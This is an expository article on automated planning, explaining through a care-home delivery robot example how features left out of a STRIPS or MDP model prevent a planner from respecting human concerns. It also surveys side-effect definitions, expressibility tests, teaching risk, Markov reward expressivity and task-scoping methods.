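# Unmodelled features in planning: how the choice of abstraction decides which human concerns a plan can respect

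## What a planning model contains and what it leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a set of available actions and a goal, and searches for a course of action that leads from the start to the goal. It works from a domain model, which describes the features of a state, the actions, and what each action changes. A feature is one measurable property of a state, such as a robot's position or battery charge. In planning languages, a feature is called a fluent or a state variable.

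During its search, a planner tries out actions and compares the results with its goal entirely within its model, so a property that the model lacks cannot count for or against any plan. Such properties are called unmodelled features, and people care about many of them. The choice of features therefore determines, before the search begins, which human concerns a plan can respect.

A robot in a care home might carry parcels from a storeroom to the nurses' desk. It can go by a corridor past the residents' bedrooms in 4 minutes or by a service passage in 6. At night, a robot rolling past the bedrooms wakes some of the residents. The engineer who wrote the robot's domain model included its position, its battery and whether it has the parcel, but nothing about sleeping residents.

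### States as sets of true statements

Symbolic planning describes a state by listing what is true in it. In STRIPS, a notation that dates from 1971, a problem has four parts, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write as ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F is a finite set of fluents, each of them true or false. I is the initial state, the subset of F that is true at the start. A is the set of actions, and G is the goal, a set of fluents that must be true at the end. Every action a comes with three lists: its preconditions Pre(a), the fluents it makes true, Add(a), and the fluents it makes false, Del(a). The transition from a state s to the next one is then bookkeeping:

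next state = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), provided that Pre(a) ⊆ s

Applying an action to a state removes the facts the action deletes, inserts those it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. Planning researchers call that last part the frame assumption. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal G. Where actions have costs, an optimal plan has the lowest total cost.

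For the care home, F needs only six fluents: at-storeroom, at-corridor, at-passage, at-desk, battery-charged and has-parcel. Four actions are enough.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter corridor | at-storeroom, battery-charged | at-corridor | at-storeroom | 2 |
| Corridor to desk | at-corridor, battery-charged | at-desk | at-corridor | 2 |
| Enter passage | at-storeroom, battery-charged | at-passage | at-storeroom | 3 |
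| Passage to desk | at-passage, battery-charged | at-desk | at-passage | 3 |

The robot starts in the storeroom with a charged battery and the parcel, and the goal is {at-desk, has-parcel}. Both routes are valid plans. An optimal planner always returns the corridor route, whether it is noon or 3 a.m.

Engineers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Version 3.0 added constraints, which *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) describes as conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan visits. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) defines several operators for these constraints, including Always(φ), which requires the formula φ to hold in every state of the sequence, and Sometime(φ), which requires it to hold in at least one. The formula φ can refer only to fluents in F. The care-home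 manager could therefore impose Always(battery-charged) or Always(not at-corridor), but not Always(residents-asleep), because F has no fluent for whether residents are asleep.

Because residents-asleep is not in F, it has no truth value in the care-home model, and no action can change it. STRIPS treats a fluent as false when a state does not list it, but that rule applies only to fluents in F, so the omission does not imply that the residents are awake.

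### States as lists of feature values

The second form, the Markov decision process (MDP), allows for chance and for degrees of success. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2024) present it alongside STRIPS in *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs*. An MDP has states and actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a) that assigns a number to each state and action. It also has a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every state, and the best policy maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ,aₜ), the discounted sum of rewards over time.

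A state can be a bare label, but in AI it is usually a list of feature values. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) calls MDPs of this kind "factored". The standard illustration, from the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a lab. Its state has six features: location (five values), tidiness of the lab (five values), and four yes-or-no features for whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether the user has asked for coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. There are therefore 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. One possible reward function subtracts 3 points for an unanswered coffee request, 2 for undelivered mail, and up to 4 for mess in the lab. Each penalty depends on one or more of these features. No feature records whether the user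 is in a meeting when the robot brings the coffee, so no reward function over these states can penalize interrupting a meeting.

MDPs usually make the Markov assumption, that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next. This assumption concerns only the prediction of features already in the model, so it doesn't force a modeller to include everything that matters. The care-home model can predict all of its own features perfectly while leaving out the residents, because whether they are asleep doesn't affect where the robot will be in two minutes or how much charge it will have left.

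### Deleting features

A state abstraction is a map that treats several detailed states as one, so that the planner has fewer states to consider. The simplest kind deletes features. Canonaco and colleagues call this a projection, which keeps only a chosen subset F̄ of the fluents. The initial state I becomes I ∩ F̄, the goal G becomes G ∩ F̄, and each action keeps only the preconditions and effects in F̄.

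Suppose a fuller care-home model included the fluent residents-asleep, which entering the corridor deletes. If the goal also included residents-asleep, only a plan that used the passage could achieve it. Projecting this model onto the six original fluents merges any two states that differ only in whether the residents are asleep. The corridor action then only changes position, and the goal shrinks to {at-desk, has-parcel}. The result is a well-formed problem with a 4-minute solution and no trace of the omitted concern.

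How much this matters depends on what the planner does with the smaller problem. Canonaco and colleagues explain that in symbolic planning, the abstract problem usually guides a search through the original one. The planner still checks each step against the full model, so deleting the fluent does no lasting harm. Researchers working on MDPs more often solve the abstract problem and apply the solution directly. The care home's planner also does this, and its situation is rather worse because there was never a full model to go back to.

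MDPs are a partial exception, because one common method sets the reward of a merged state to a weighted average over the detailed states inside it. Suppose the detailed reward subtracts 10 points for entering the corridor while residents sleep, and the weights put them asleep half the time. The abstract model would then subtract 5 points for entering the corridor at any hour. With another point subtracted per minute of travel, the total penalty would be 9 points for the corridor and 6 for the passage, so the robot would take the passage even in the middle of the day. This average is a crude way to account for the residents' sleep, but it is better than ignoring it, and it is possible only because somebody had already written the penalty into the detailed model.

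### Why every usable model omits nearly everything

The simplest reason to leave features out is that each one multiplies the number of states. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ states. If the care-home robot has four possible positions, ten battery levels and a parcel that it has or lacks, its model has 80 states. Adding a feature for each of twelve bedrooms, recording whether its occupant is asleep, raises the total to 327,680. Factored notation makes large models easier to write down. For one simple behaviour of the office robot, Boutilier and colleagues replace a table of 160,000 transition probabilities with 66 numbers. But they warn that a compact description does not guarantee that anyone can solve the problem. Guestrin and colleagues note that the computation required by exact methods can grow exponentially even in the size of the compact description.

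Modellers choose what to include based on the task. In *Domain*, a page of an online PDDL reference, Green and Dolejsi tell readers to model only the aspects of the problem that they are trying to solve. Their example is a building site with predicates for bricks, foundations, cables and windows. They note that they left out the builder, whom the manager of a larger site might want to model. This is sound advice as a lesson in PDDL, but it means that nobody could use that domain to state a rule about the builder's safety.

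A more formal criterion has the same result. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes a variable as irrelevant if removing it has no effect on the rewards a policy can obtain in a given task. Very few variables pass that test outright, since a policy can often behave in some odd way that makes a variable matter, so the paper's approach first restricts the robot's behaviour. If the robot is confined to the kitchen, for example, everything about the backyard can be removed. If the reward counts only minutes and deliveries, the residents' sleep is irrelevant by this criterion and deleting it is correct, because the criterion keeps only variables that affect the reward.

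Some recent robot systems choose what to model separately for each task. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the task instruction determines a small set of state variables to track, and perception tools fill in their values. An instruction to take a parcel to the nurses' desk does not mention residents, and it is unclear whether the system would include a variable for their sleep.

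Even with unlimited computing power, a modeller would leave out some things that matter. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue that every model of a complex real setting is incomplete, whether written by a person or learned from data, because nobody can anticipate all the undesirable effects at design time. They describe a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yielded to pedestrians and obeyed traffic rules, but which drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. Driving this way is optimal if the objective is to minimise travel time. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. A developer whose test households all slept in beds would have had little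 reason to anticipate it.

### Side effects and six kinds of incomplete goal

Waking a resident is a side effect of the robot's plan. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that executing a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, so a side effect need not be bad.

The words "real world" matter in that definition. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, from the same year, Klassen and colleagues had defined a side effect as a change to the state. In STRIPS, they measured it by counting the fluents whose truth value differs between start and finish, excluding changes specified by the goal. The two care-home routes have the same count because both make at-storeroom false and change no other fluent outside the goal. A planner that minimised the count would therefore have no reason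 to prefer the passage. Waking the resident is a side effect only under the real-world definition, which is the one used below.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list six situations in which a goal can fail to rule out a side effect that people mind. The care-home versions here are additions to their list.

1. The model matches the world, but the person who sets the goal does not realise that the side effect can happen. The model includes residents-asleep, and the manager never thought that wheels on linoleum could wake anyone.
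2. The person understands both the world and the model but misreads what a fluent refers to. The manager protects a fluent called quiet-hours, which in fact tracks whether the lights are dimmed.
3. The person does not know all the fluents. The one for sleep exists, and nobody told the manager.
4. The model has no vocabulary for the side effect. The manager may know perfectly well that the corridor route wakes people and still cannot make avoiding it part of the goal, at least not directly.
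5. The model has the vocabulary but gets the dynamics wrong. It includes residents-asleep, yet its corridor action leaves that fluent unchanged, so a plan that looks harmless wakes people anyway.
6. The person expects the system to fill in the obvious, as a human porter would.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise think that building a model by hand gives some protection against the first three failures, because whoever chooses the fluents has to think about that part of the world and knows what the symbols mean. They expect these failures to become more common as planners start using models learned from data, though a learned model with a large vocabulary may also be able to express more side effects.

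The subject here is missing vocabulary, number 4 on the list. Someone who forgot a hazard, misread a symbol, did not know the available vocabulary or relied on common sense can repair the goal with existing fluents once they see the problem. If the dynamics are wrong, the action's effects need correcting. But if the vocabulary is missing, even a manager who forgets and misreads nothing has no symbol for the concern to put in the goal.

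*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* gives an example of the contrasting case, an underspecified feature, which the model contains but whose importance the goal doesn't specify. A robot truck has to reach a factory, and it coats every cell it touches with oil that a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model has fluents for oil on the ground, so a planner can work out which of the animals' possible goals each route would block. The direct route blocks all three, while a plan that stops to clean some of the cells blocks one. Without the oil fluents, the planner could not compute any effect of cleaning, so it would choose the direct route to avoid the extra steps.

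All six failures look the same to anyone on the ward at night, because in each one the robot comes down the corridor and wakes somebody. The failure is missing vocabulary if, as in the care home, no fluent in the domain file and no combination of fluents (there is a formal test for this) tracks the residents' sleep. The manager can still ban the corridor outright, which adds two minutes to every delivery, but cannot limit the ban to the night, because the model doesn't represent the time of day either.

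## When a human concern can be stated in a model

The care-home manager is happy for the robot to use the corridor at noon but not at 3 a.m. The two trips are identical in the robot's model, with the same three positions, a charged battery throughout and the parcel on board. Comparing trips this way can be used to test whether any concern can be stated in a model.

### The test and its proof

A concern is a rule that accepts some courses of events and rejects others. Let h be a course of events, meaning everything that happens in the world while a plan runs. Let m(h) be its record in the model, which lists the actions and the value of every modelled feature at every step. Let c(h) be the verdict, accept or reject. The concern is expressible exactly when, for all possible courses of events h₁ and h₂,

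if m(h₁) = m(h₂), then c(h₁) = c(h₂)

In other words, two courses of events that look the same in the model must receive the same verdict.

No constraint, penalty or reward over the model can express a concern that fails this test. Any such function g takes only the record as input, so if h₁ and h₂ have the same record, g has the same value for both. A more elaborate rule or a larger penalty doesn't help, because a million-point penalty for the 3 a.m. trip is also a million-point penalty for the noon trip. If the manager accepts one trip and rejects the other, every g is wrong about at least one of them.

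Conversely, suppose that courses of events with the same record always receive the same verdict. Then g can assign that verdict to the record, so g matches the concern's verdict on every possible course of events. This proves only that a suitable rule exists. It may still be impossible to express in a particular notation, and reward functions have this problem.

The same argument applies when actions have uncertain results. Two policies that produce the same records with the same probabilities have the same expected reward under any reward function over the model.

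A missing feature does no harm if the modelled features track it perfectly in every situation that can occur. If residents slept exactly when the ward lights were off, a fluent for the lights would be enough, and the manager could ban the corridor whenever the lights were off. This would no longer work if a resident napped with the lights on. A concern can therefore be expressible in one building but not in another that uses the same domain file.

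The limit also applies to rewards that a neural network computes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a model that predicts rewards from camera images. Two scenes that differ in a relevant way can get the same reward if the difference is out of view, because their images are identical. The paper describes this limitation as theoretical, since its two cameras usually show the entire scene.

### Four failures with different repairs

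The care home robot's model lacks the feature residents-asleep. Fixing this means adding the feature, how actions affect it, and a way for the robot to find out its value.

A model can also contain the right feature but merge values that people want to keep apart. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a state abstraction that rounds every non-negative number up to a whole number. If the number is a robot's distance from a person in metres, then 0.1 and 0.9 both become 1, and nobody can require the robot to stay half a metre away. This is easier to overlook than an absent feature, because a search of the domain file for "distance" will still find the feature. Algorithms that simplify models automatically can cause either failure.

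In a third kind of failure, the model includes the fluent residents-asleep, but its corridor action leaves that fluent unchanged. The manager can now write Always(residents-asleep), and a log of what really happened at night would show the robot violating it. But when planning, the planner has only the record the model predicts, in which the residents stay asleep whichever route the robot takes. Both routes satisfy the constraint, so the planner picks the corridor and reports that the plan meets the manager's requirement. To catch this failure and correct the action, someone has to apply the test to predicted records as well as true ones.

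The remaining failure occurs when a concern depends on history. Suppose the manager will tolerate one pass along the corridor each night, but not two. The full record shows how often the robot has used the corridor, so the concern passes the test, and a constraint on the whole sequence of states could express it. A reward R(s,a) cannot express it, because the robot is in the same state both times it enters the corridor.

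The usual repair is to add the relevant history to the state, here with a fluent such as corridor-used-tonight. *Rewarding Behaviors* automates this step. A designer attaches rewards to formulas about past states, and an algorithm works out what history the state must record. *FORM* (2025) describes a more recent device, the reward machine, as a finite-state machine that represents a reward function and whose current state serves as an external memory. The machine changes state in response to high-level events, such as the robot entering the corridor. Those events are abstractions of the environment's states, so a reward machine for the original care-home model could count trips along the corridor but not the residents they woke.

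### Conservative constraints and their price

A concern that fails the test has no exact rule, but it may have a conservative one, which rejects a record whenever a harmful course of events could produce it. This rule forbids every case of the harm, along with any harmless case that has the same record. No rule over the same features can permit more and still prevent all of the harm.

In the care home, that rule is a complete ban on the corridor. How much time it adds depends on what else the model contains. Suppose the robot makes 20 trips a day, 5 of them at night, and each detour through the passage takes 2 extra minutes. Suppose also that a closed bedroom door blocks the noise, and at least one door is open on one night trip in five.

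| Features the rule can use | Rule | Detours per day | Extra minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Never use the corridor | 20 | 40 |
| Position, clock | Avoid the corridor at night | 5 | 10 |
| Position, clock, open doors | Avoid the corridor at night if a bedroom door is open | 1 | 2 |

All three rules protect the residents equally well, and none uses a feature for sleep. Even the last rule is a little too strict, since the person behind the open door may be awake. Adding the clock saves 30 minutes of robot time a day, and adding the doors saves another 8, which the home can weigh against the price of door sensors. The extra computation is small. Adding one yes-or-no feature for night and another for any open door to the earlier 80-state model gives 320 states, compared with 327,680 if the model instead tracked whether each of twelve residents is asleep.

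A planner can therefore sometimes respect a quantity missing from its model, though not exactly. A conservative constraint also depends on somebody knowing about the harm and recognising which modelled situations might involve it. Sometimes the constraint is too restrictive to be practical. If the passage is closed for repairs, banning the corridor leaves the robot with no way to deliver anything. A self-driving car with no feature for puddles could avoid soaking pedestrians by driving slowly past every pavement in all weathers, but its owner would probably not tolerate that for long.

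The reward can also come from outside the model. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it rewards based on those observations. A night nurse could press a button that penalises the robot whenever a resident wakes. The penalty would then depend on sleep, but a planner whose model omits the time and the doors could predict only its average. Suppose one corridor trip in twenty passes an open door at night, and each of those trips wakes someone. A penalty equivalent to P minutes would add an average of P/20 minutes to each corridor trip, while the detour through the passage adds 2 minutes. The robot would therefore always take the corridor if P were below 40 and always take the passage if P were above 40, so no value of P would make it take the passage only at night.

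### Teaching risk

The test gives a yes or no, though some omissions matter much more than others. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, propose a measure of how much an incomplete set of features could matter. They consider a learner that imitates a teacher. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w\*·f(s), where f(s) is the list of feature values in state s and the weights w\* form a vector of length 1. The learner observes only A f(s), where A is a matrix that can drop features or blend them together. Any direction v with Av = 0 is a change in the features that makes no difference to what the learner observes. The teaching risk is

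ρ(A; w\*) = the maximum of w\*·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

The teaching risk equals the length of the part of w\* that lies in the unobserved directions. Suppose w\* gives prompt delivery a weight of 0.6 and undisturbed sleep a weight of 0.8, so that its length is 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). If the learner observes only delivery, the unobserved directions are those in which only sleep varies, so the maximum is at v = (0, 1) and the teaching risk is 0.8. The risk would be 0.6 if the learner observed only sleep, and zero if it observed both.

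The number ρ limits how much worse than its teacher an imitator can do. Suppose the learner exactly matches the teacher's discounted totals on everything it observes. Haug and colleagues show that its true reward then differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their full lists of totals, including the unobserved ones. If the care-home learner matches its teacher on delivery but falls 3 units short on sleep, the bound is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is also the actual loss in this case. If the match is imperfect, the bound includes an extra term that grows with the mismatch.

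One of their examples shows how an incomplete set of features can undermine a perfect demonstration. Five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then alternate between the last two cells. A learner that matches this policy's visits to the middle cell might instead go to the left-hand end and alternate between the two worst cells, because it can't tell the two policies apart. The teaching risk here is 1, the maximum, since the only cell the learner can identify has a reward of zero. The teacher gets a better guarantee by demonstrating a worse policy, which alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner might still adopt the mirror image of that policy, but it would lose much less.

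In experiments on 20 × 20 grids, the learners' performance varied less as teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general". They also tested a teacher that repeatedly added whichever available feature reduced the risk most. Its learners consistently did better than learners given random features, but did slightly worse than those whose teacher simulated the effect of every candidate feature, which took far longer to run.

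Calculating teaching risk requires the true weights, including those on features the learner lacks. It can help someone who has a list of concerns decide which sensor to buy, but it won't reveal a concern that nobody has listed. Teaching risk also depends on units. If the weight of 0.8 applied to hours of sleep, switching to minutes would divide the weight by 60, and after rescaling the weights to length 1, the teaching risk would be about 0.02. The bound would still hold, because distances along the sleep feature would be 60 times larger. Comparing teaching risks therefore makes sense only if the features have comparable scales.

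### Whether any reward fits the acceptable policies

A manager will probably start by saying which ways of running the robot are acceptable, since that is easier than choosing a vector of weights. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when a reward function can capture such a judgment. They start with an MDP without its reward function. A set of acceptable policies can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies, which assign one action to every state. A reward function captures the set if every acceptable policy achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward from the starting state and every other policy achieves less. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history.

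Some sets of policies have no such reward. Suppose the care-home robot returns to the storeroom after each delivery. The manager wants it to go out by one route and back by the other, so that neither the residents nor the laundry staff in the passage meet it twice on a round trip. The two acceptable policies are to take the corridor out and the passage back, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then either route is an optimal choice at the storeroom and either is an optimal choice at the desk. But then taking the same route both ways is also optimal, whether it is the corridor or the passage.

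This has the same structure as a two-state example in the paper by Abel and colleagues, who compare it to the logical function XOR. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to some list of permitted actions for each state. The list for the desk cannot depend on which route the robot chose at the storeroom. The instruction "always go in the same direction" fails the condition for the same reason when the state records only a position on a grid.

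Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It first calculates how often each policy π takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps:

d(s,a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), when the robot follows π

A policy's expected reward is the sum of R(s,a) × d(s,a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in the unknown rewards, so a linear program can search for them. The program requires the acceptable policies to have equal expected reward and to beat the others by a margin ε, which it maximizes. If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm returns the reward function. If not, as in the round-trip example, no Markov reward captures the set of acceptable policies.

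The program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. A series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one, and this series must pass through the fringe before it reaches the acceptable set. This is why the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, although that input includes the list of acceptable policies, which may be very long.

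Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of policies in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what managers want, but these results show that the failures also occur outside specially constructed examples.

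### What a failed reward test can mean

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithms to identify when a representation of state "might be insufficient". The representation in the round-trip example is insufficient because it doesn't record how the robot reached the desk. If the engineer adds a fluent that records this, a reward can subtract a point for going back the same way. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work resolved the XOR example with a simple procedure for constructing new states.

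No reward can distinguish an acceptable policy from an unacceptable one if they differ only in a state that the robot never reaches, because both produce the same events. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferences of this kind from the start because they hold that a goal should rank outcomes.

Requiring all acceptable policies to tie can also be too strict. If the manager objects only to using the corridor both ways, the other three policies cannot tie unless the fourth ties with them. Abel and colleagues offer a looser criterion that lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A small penalty for each trip through the corridor satisfies this criterion.

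The problem may also be the use of a single number as the reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, allows several reward functions, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. His solution to the XOR example, applied to the round trip, uses one reward to require a discounted total of at least 2 passage trips and another to require no more than 8, out of a possible 10. Taking the passage both ways scores 10, never taking it scores 0, and the two acceptable policies score about 5. This solution leaves the states unchanged, so they were already adequate. Miura proves that the approach works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same values of d(s,a) as an unacceptable one. That condition is a version of the expressibility test for policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly interprets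 the result of Abel and colleagues as a limitation of Markov rewards for representing goals.

Attitudes to risk can also cause a failure. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, its best choice is the opposite of the first reward. A Markov policy cannot do this unless the state records the first reward, so the repair is again to add memory.

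The algorithm cannot detect that the model lacks a clock. Without one, "corridor by day, passage by night" assigns two different actions to the same state, so it isn't a policy and the manager cannot include it in the acceptable set. Abel's thesis makes a related point about learning, that an agent cannot learn a good policy that its abstract states cannot represent. The manager could instead go through a log of individual trips and mark each one as acceptable or not. The noon trip and the 3 a.m. trip would then have the same record but opposite verdicts, which would show that the model lacks a feature, though not which one.

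## How planners decide automatically which features to drop

An engineer could respond to the manager's log by writing one large model that covers the clock, the doors, the residents and anything else a delivery might affect. In *Task Scoping*, Fishman, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call such a model open-scope, meaning it contains more than any single task needs. Searching it directly is usually too slow, so a program trims it before each task. The trimming rule determines which features the planner works with, and most such rules start from the goal or the reward.

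Trimming can turn an underspecified feature into an unmodelled one. If the full model contains residents-asleep and the goal doesn't mention it, the manager can still add it to the goal. Once the program removes the feature, the planner can't consider it, just as if the engineer had never included it in the model.

### Working backwards from the goal

Task scoping is an algorithm that removes features and actions that no optimal plan needs. It treats the goal as the precondition of a dummy final action, which is the only action it marks as relevant at the start. It then repeats four steps.

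1. Merge relevant actions that have the same cost and the same effects on the relevant features. The merged action can run whenever any of the originals could, so its precondition joins theirs with "or".
2. Collect the conditions in the preconditions of these actions, including the goal. Set aside any condition that is true at the start and that no relevant action can disturb.
3. Mark the features in the remaining conditions as relevant.
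4. Mark every action that changes a relevant feature as relevant.

The algorithm stops when a round adds no features. It never examines individual states, so its running time depends mainly on the number of features times the number of actions.

Fishman and colleagues prove that every optimal plan for the full problem uses only the actions that remain. They take a valid plan that contains a removed action and delete that action. If this makes a later action impossible, they replace the later action with another that has the same cost and the same effects on the relevant features. The repaired plan still reaches the goal, and its total cost is lower because every action has a positive cost, so the original plan wasn't optimal.

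Suppose a robot has to move its hand to a ball. The action "move" requires a free hand and puts the hand at the ball. The action "move-and-flick" does the same but also flicks a thermostat on the way, which warms the room by one degree. It also requires the room to be below 25°C, the thermostat's maximum. Both actions cost 1, and the room starts at 21°C.

In the first round, the algorithm marks the hand's position and both actions as relevant. In the second, it merges the actions because they cost the same and have the same effect on the hand. The merged precondition is "hand free, or hand free and temperature below 25°C", which simplifies to "hand free". The hand is free at the start and neither action changes that, so the algorithm stops. It has proved temperature irrelevant, meaning that an optimal plan can ignore it. The planner has no reason to prefer one action to the other, so a robot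 that makes four such moves could leave the room at 25°C.

Now suppose the goal also requires a final temperature of at most 21°C. In the first round, the algorithm sets this condition aside because it is already true and the dummy action can't change that. By the second round, move-and-flick is relevant. Step 2 checks all the effects of relevant actions, even those on features not yet marked relevant, so the algorithm finds that move-and-flick could violate the condition and marks temperature as relevant. The two actions now differ on a relevant feature, so they can't be merged, and the planner chooses "move".

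A Minecraft example from the paper has the same structure. A character can hunt for food when it isn't hungry, which makes it hungry, or gather food when it is hungry. If the goal includes only food, the algorithm merges hunting and gathering and drops hunger. A character that starts well fed and needs one item of food will hunt once and end up hungry. To end with one item and no hunger, it would have to hunt, gather a second item and eat one of them. The planner finds this longer plan only if the goal also includes not being hungry.

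The care-home robot's goal likewise determines whether task scoping keeps residents-asleep. No action has this feature as a precondition, so task scoping drops it if the goal is only {at-desk, has-parcel}. If the goal includes residents-asleep, the algorithm keeps the feature, because entering the corridor is relevant to the delivery and wakes people. This improves on the projection described earlier, which deleted residents-asleep from the goal along with the feature.

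The manager therefore has to state the concern before the algorithm runs, or somebody has to run it again on the full model. Planners that count side effects by comparing fluents at the start and finish have the same problem, since they can't count a change in a fluent that task scoping has removed. Goals describe only the final state, so a limit that must hold throughout the plan needs a history fluent like corridor-used-tonight, which the goal requires to be false.

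As a further safeguard, the engineer could run the finished plan through the full model, which still exists. This takes only one update per action, even if searching that model is impractical. The engineer could then list every feature the plan changes and show the list to the manager before the robot moves.

### What trimming saves

The savings are large enough that few engineers would give them up. In the first version of the Minecraft experiments, task scoping reduced the model from about 10¹³⁵ states to about 10²⁸ for the task of making a bed. Planning time fell from about 57 minutes to about 3.5 minutes, including the time to trim the model. Fishman and colleagues ran a later version in the planner's optimal mode, and the planner ran out of memory on the full model after more than 70 minutes. With task scoping, which kept 25 of the 106 actions, it finished in 3 minutes.

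Trimming saves more time when a problem contains more irrelevant material. In a simulated playroom, the full problem took 703 seconds to solve with 18 actions and 3,510 seconds with 194, while the trimmed problem always took about 400. The researchers also joined four standard planning benchmarks into one model with 1,809 actions. One task needed only 37 of them, and trimming cut its total time from 363 seconds to 13. For small tasks, trimming can take longer than the time it saves. A problem about making wooden planks took 1.7 seconds to solve without trimming and 6.1 with it.

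Declaring a concern undoes some of this saving. If sleep is part of the goal and a delivery can disturb it, every action that changes sleep becomes relevant, and the planner may have to keep the features those actions depend on. A long list of concerns could restore much of the original model. But a concern that no relevant action can affect adds nothing to the search, so the manager can safely list more concerns than turn out to matter.

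### Limits on lost reward

Rules for dropping features from a Markov decision process usually depend on the reward. In *Task Scoping for Efficient Planning in Open Worlds (Student Abstract)*, Kumar, Fishman and colleagues remove features that are "irrelevant to the optimal value function" in the states an optimal policy would visit. The optimal value function gives the highest expected discounted reward attainable from each state.

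Rules of this kind differ in how similar two states must be to be merged. A strict rule requires every action to earn the same reward in both states and to lead to each group of merged states with the same probability. A looser rule compares only Q\*(s,a), the highest expected discounted reward available after taking action a in state s. An even looser rule merges states if the same action is best in both.

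Exact matches are rare, so researchers also study approximate versions. Abel, who requires an abstraction to preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct and reduce planning or learning time, analyses four classes of approximate abstraction for which the loss in reward is bounded. A simple case shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose that within each group of merged states, Q\*(s,a) varies by at most ε for every action. Choose one state r from each group and use its best action, a, throughout the group. In another state s of the group, where the best action is b,

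Q\*(s,a) ≥ Q\*(r,a) − ε ≥ Q\*(r,b) − ε ≥ Q\*(s,b) − 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the similarity of the two states, and the middle step holds because a is the best action in r. Each decision therefore loses at most 2ε, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

This bound covers only the reward in the model. If the care-home reward counts only minutes, two states that differ only in whether residents are asleep have the same Q\* for every action. Merging them gives ε = 0 and a guaranteed loss of zero, but the robot still wakes people every night. Even if the reward includes sleep, the bound limits only the total loss. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each minute and 2.5 for waking someone. At night it loses 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points in the corridor and 6 in the passage. A designer who accepts ε = 2.5 can merge the day and night states and use the daytime choice,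 the corridor, for both. Each night trip then scores only half a point below the best choice, well within the bound. But the trip saves 2 points of time by taking 2.5 points of sleep from the residents.

### Weighing usefulness against complexity

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people also simplify when they plan, by selecting a few causes and effects to think about. They call this selection a construal. For example, someone moving a coffee table might consider what happens when they pull it but forget the couch behind them. Their plan would be sensible within that construal, but they would back into the couch.

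The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan within the construal, U(π_c) is what that plan achieves in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes and effects considered. Forgetting the couch lowers the value of the construal because the plan is evaluated by its real consequences. But the person's utility function is the same in the construal and the real task, so an effect that makes no difference to their utility is never worth considering.

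Suppose again that a porter choosing a route at night loses 1 point for each minute and 1 for thinking about one more effect. If the penalty for waking a resident is 10 points, a porter who ignores noise takes the corridor and loses 14, while one who considers it takes the passage and loses 6. Considering noise therefore saves 8 points on the route, more than the 1 point lost by thinking about it. If the penalty is only 2.5 points, the porter who ignores noise loses 6.5, and considering it saves only half a point, less than the point lost by thinking. The best construal then leaves noise out, even though the porter cares about the residents.

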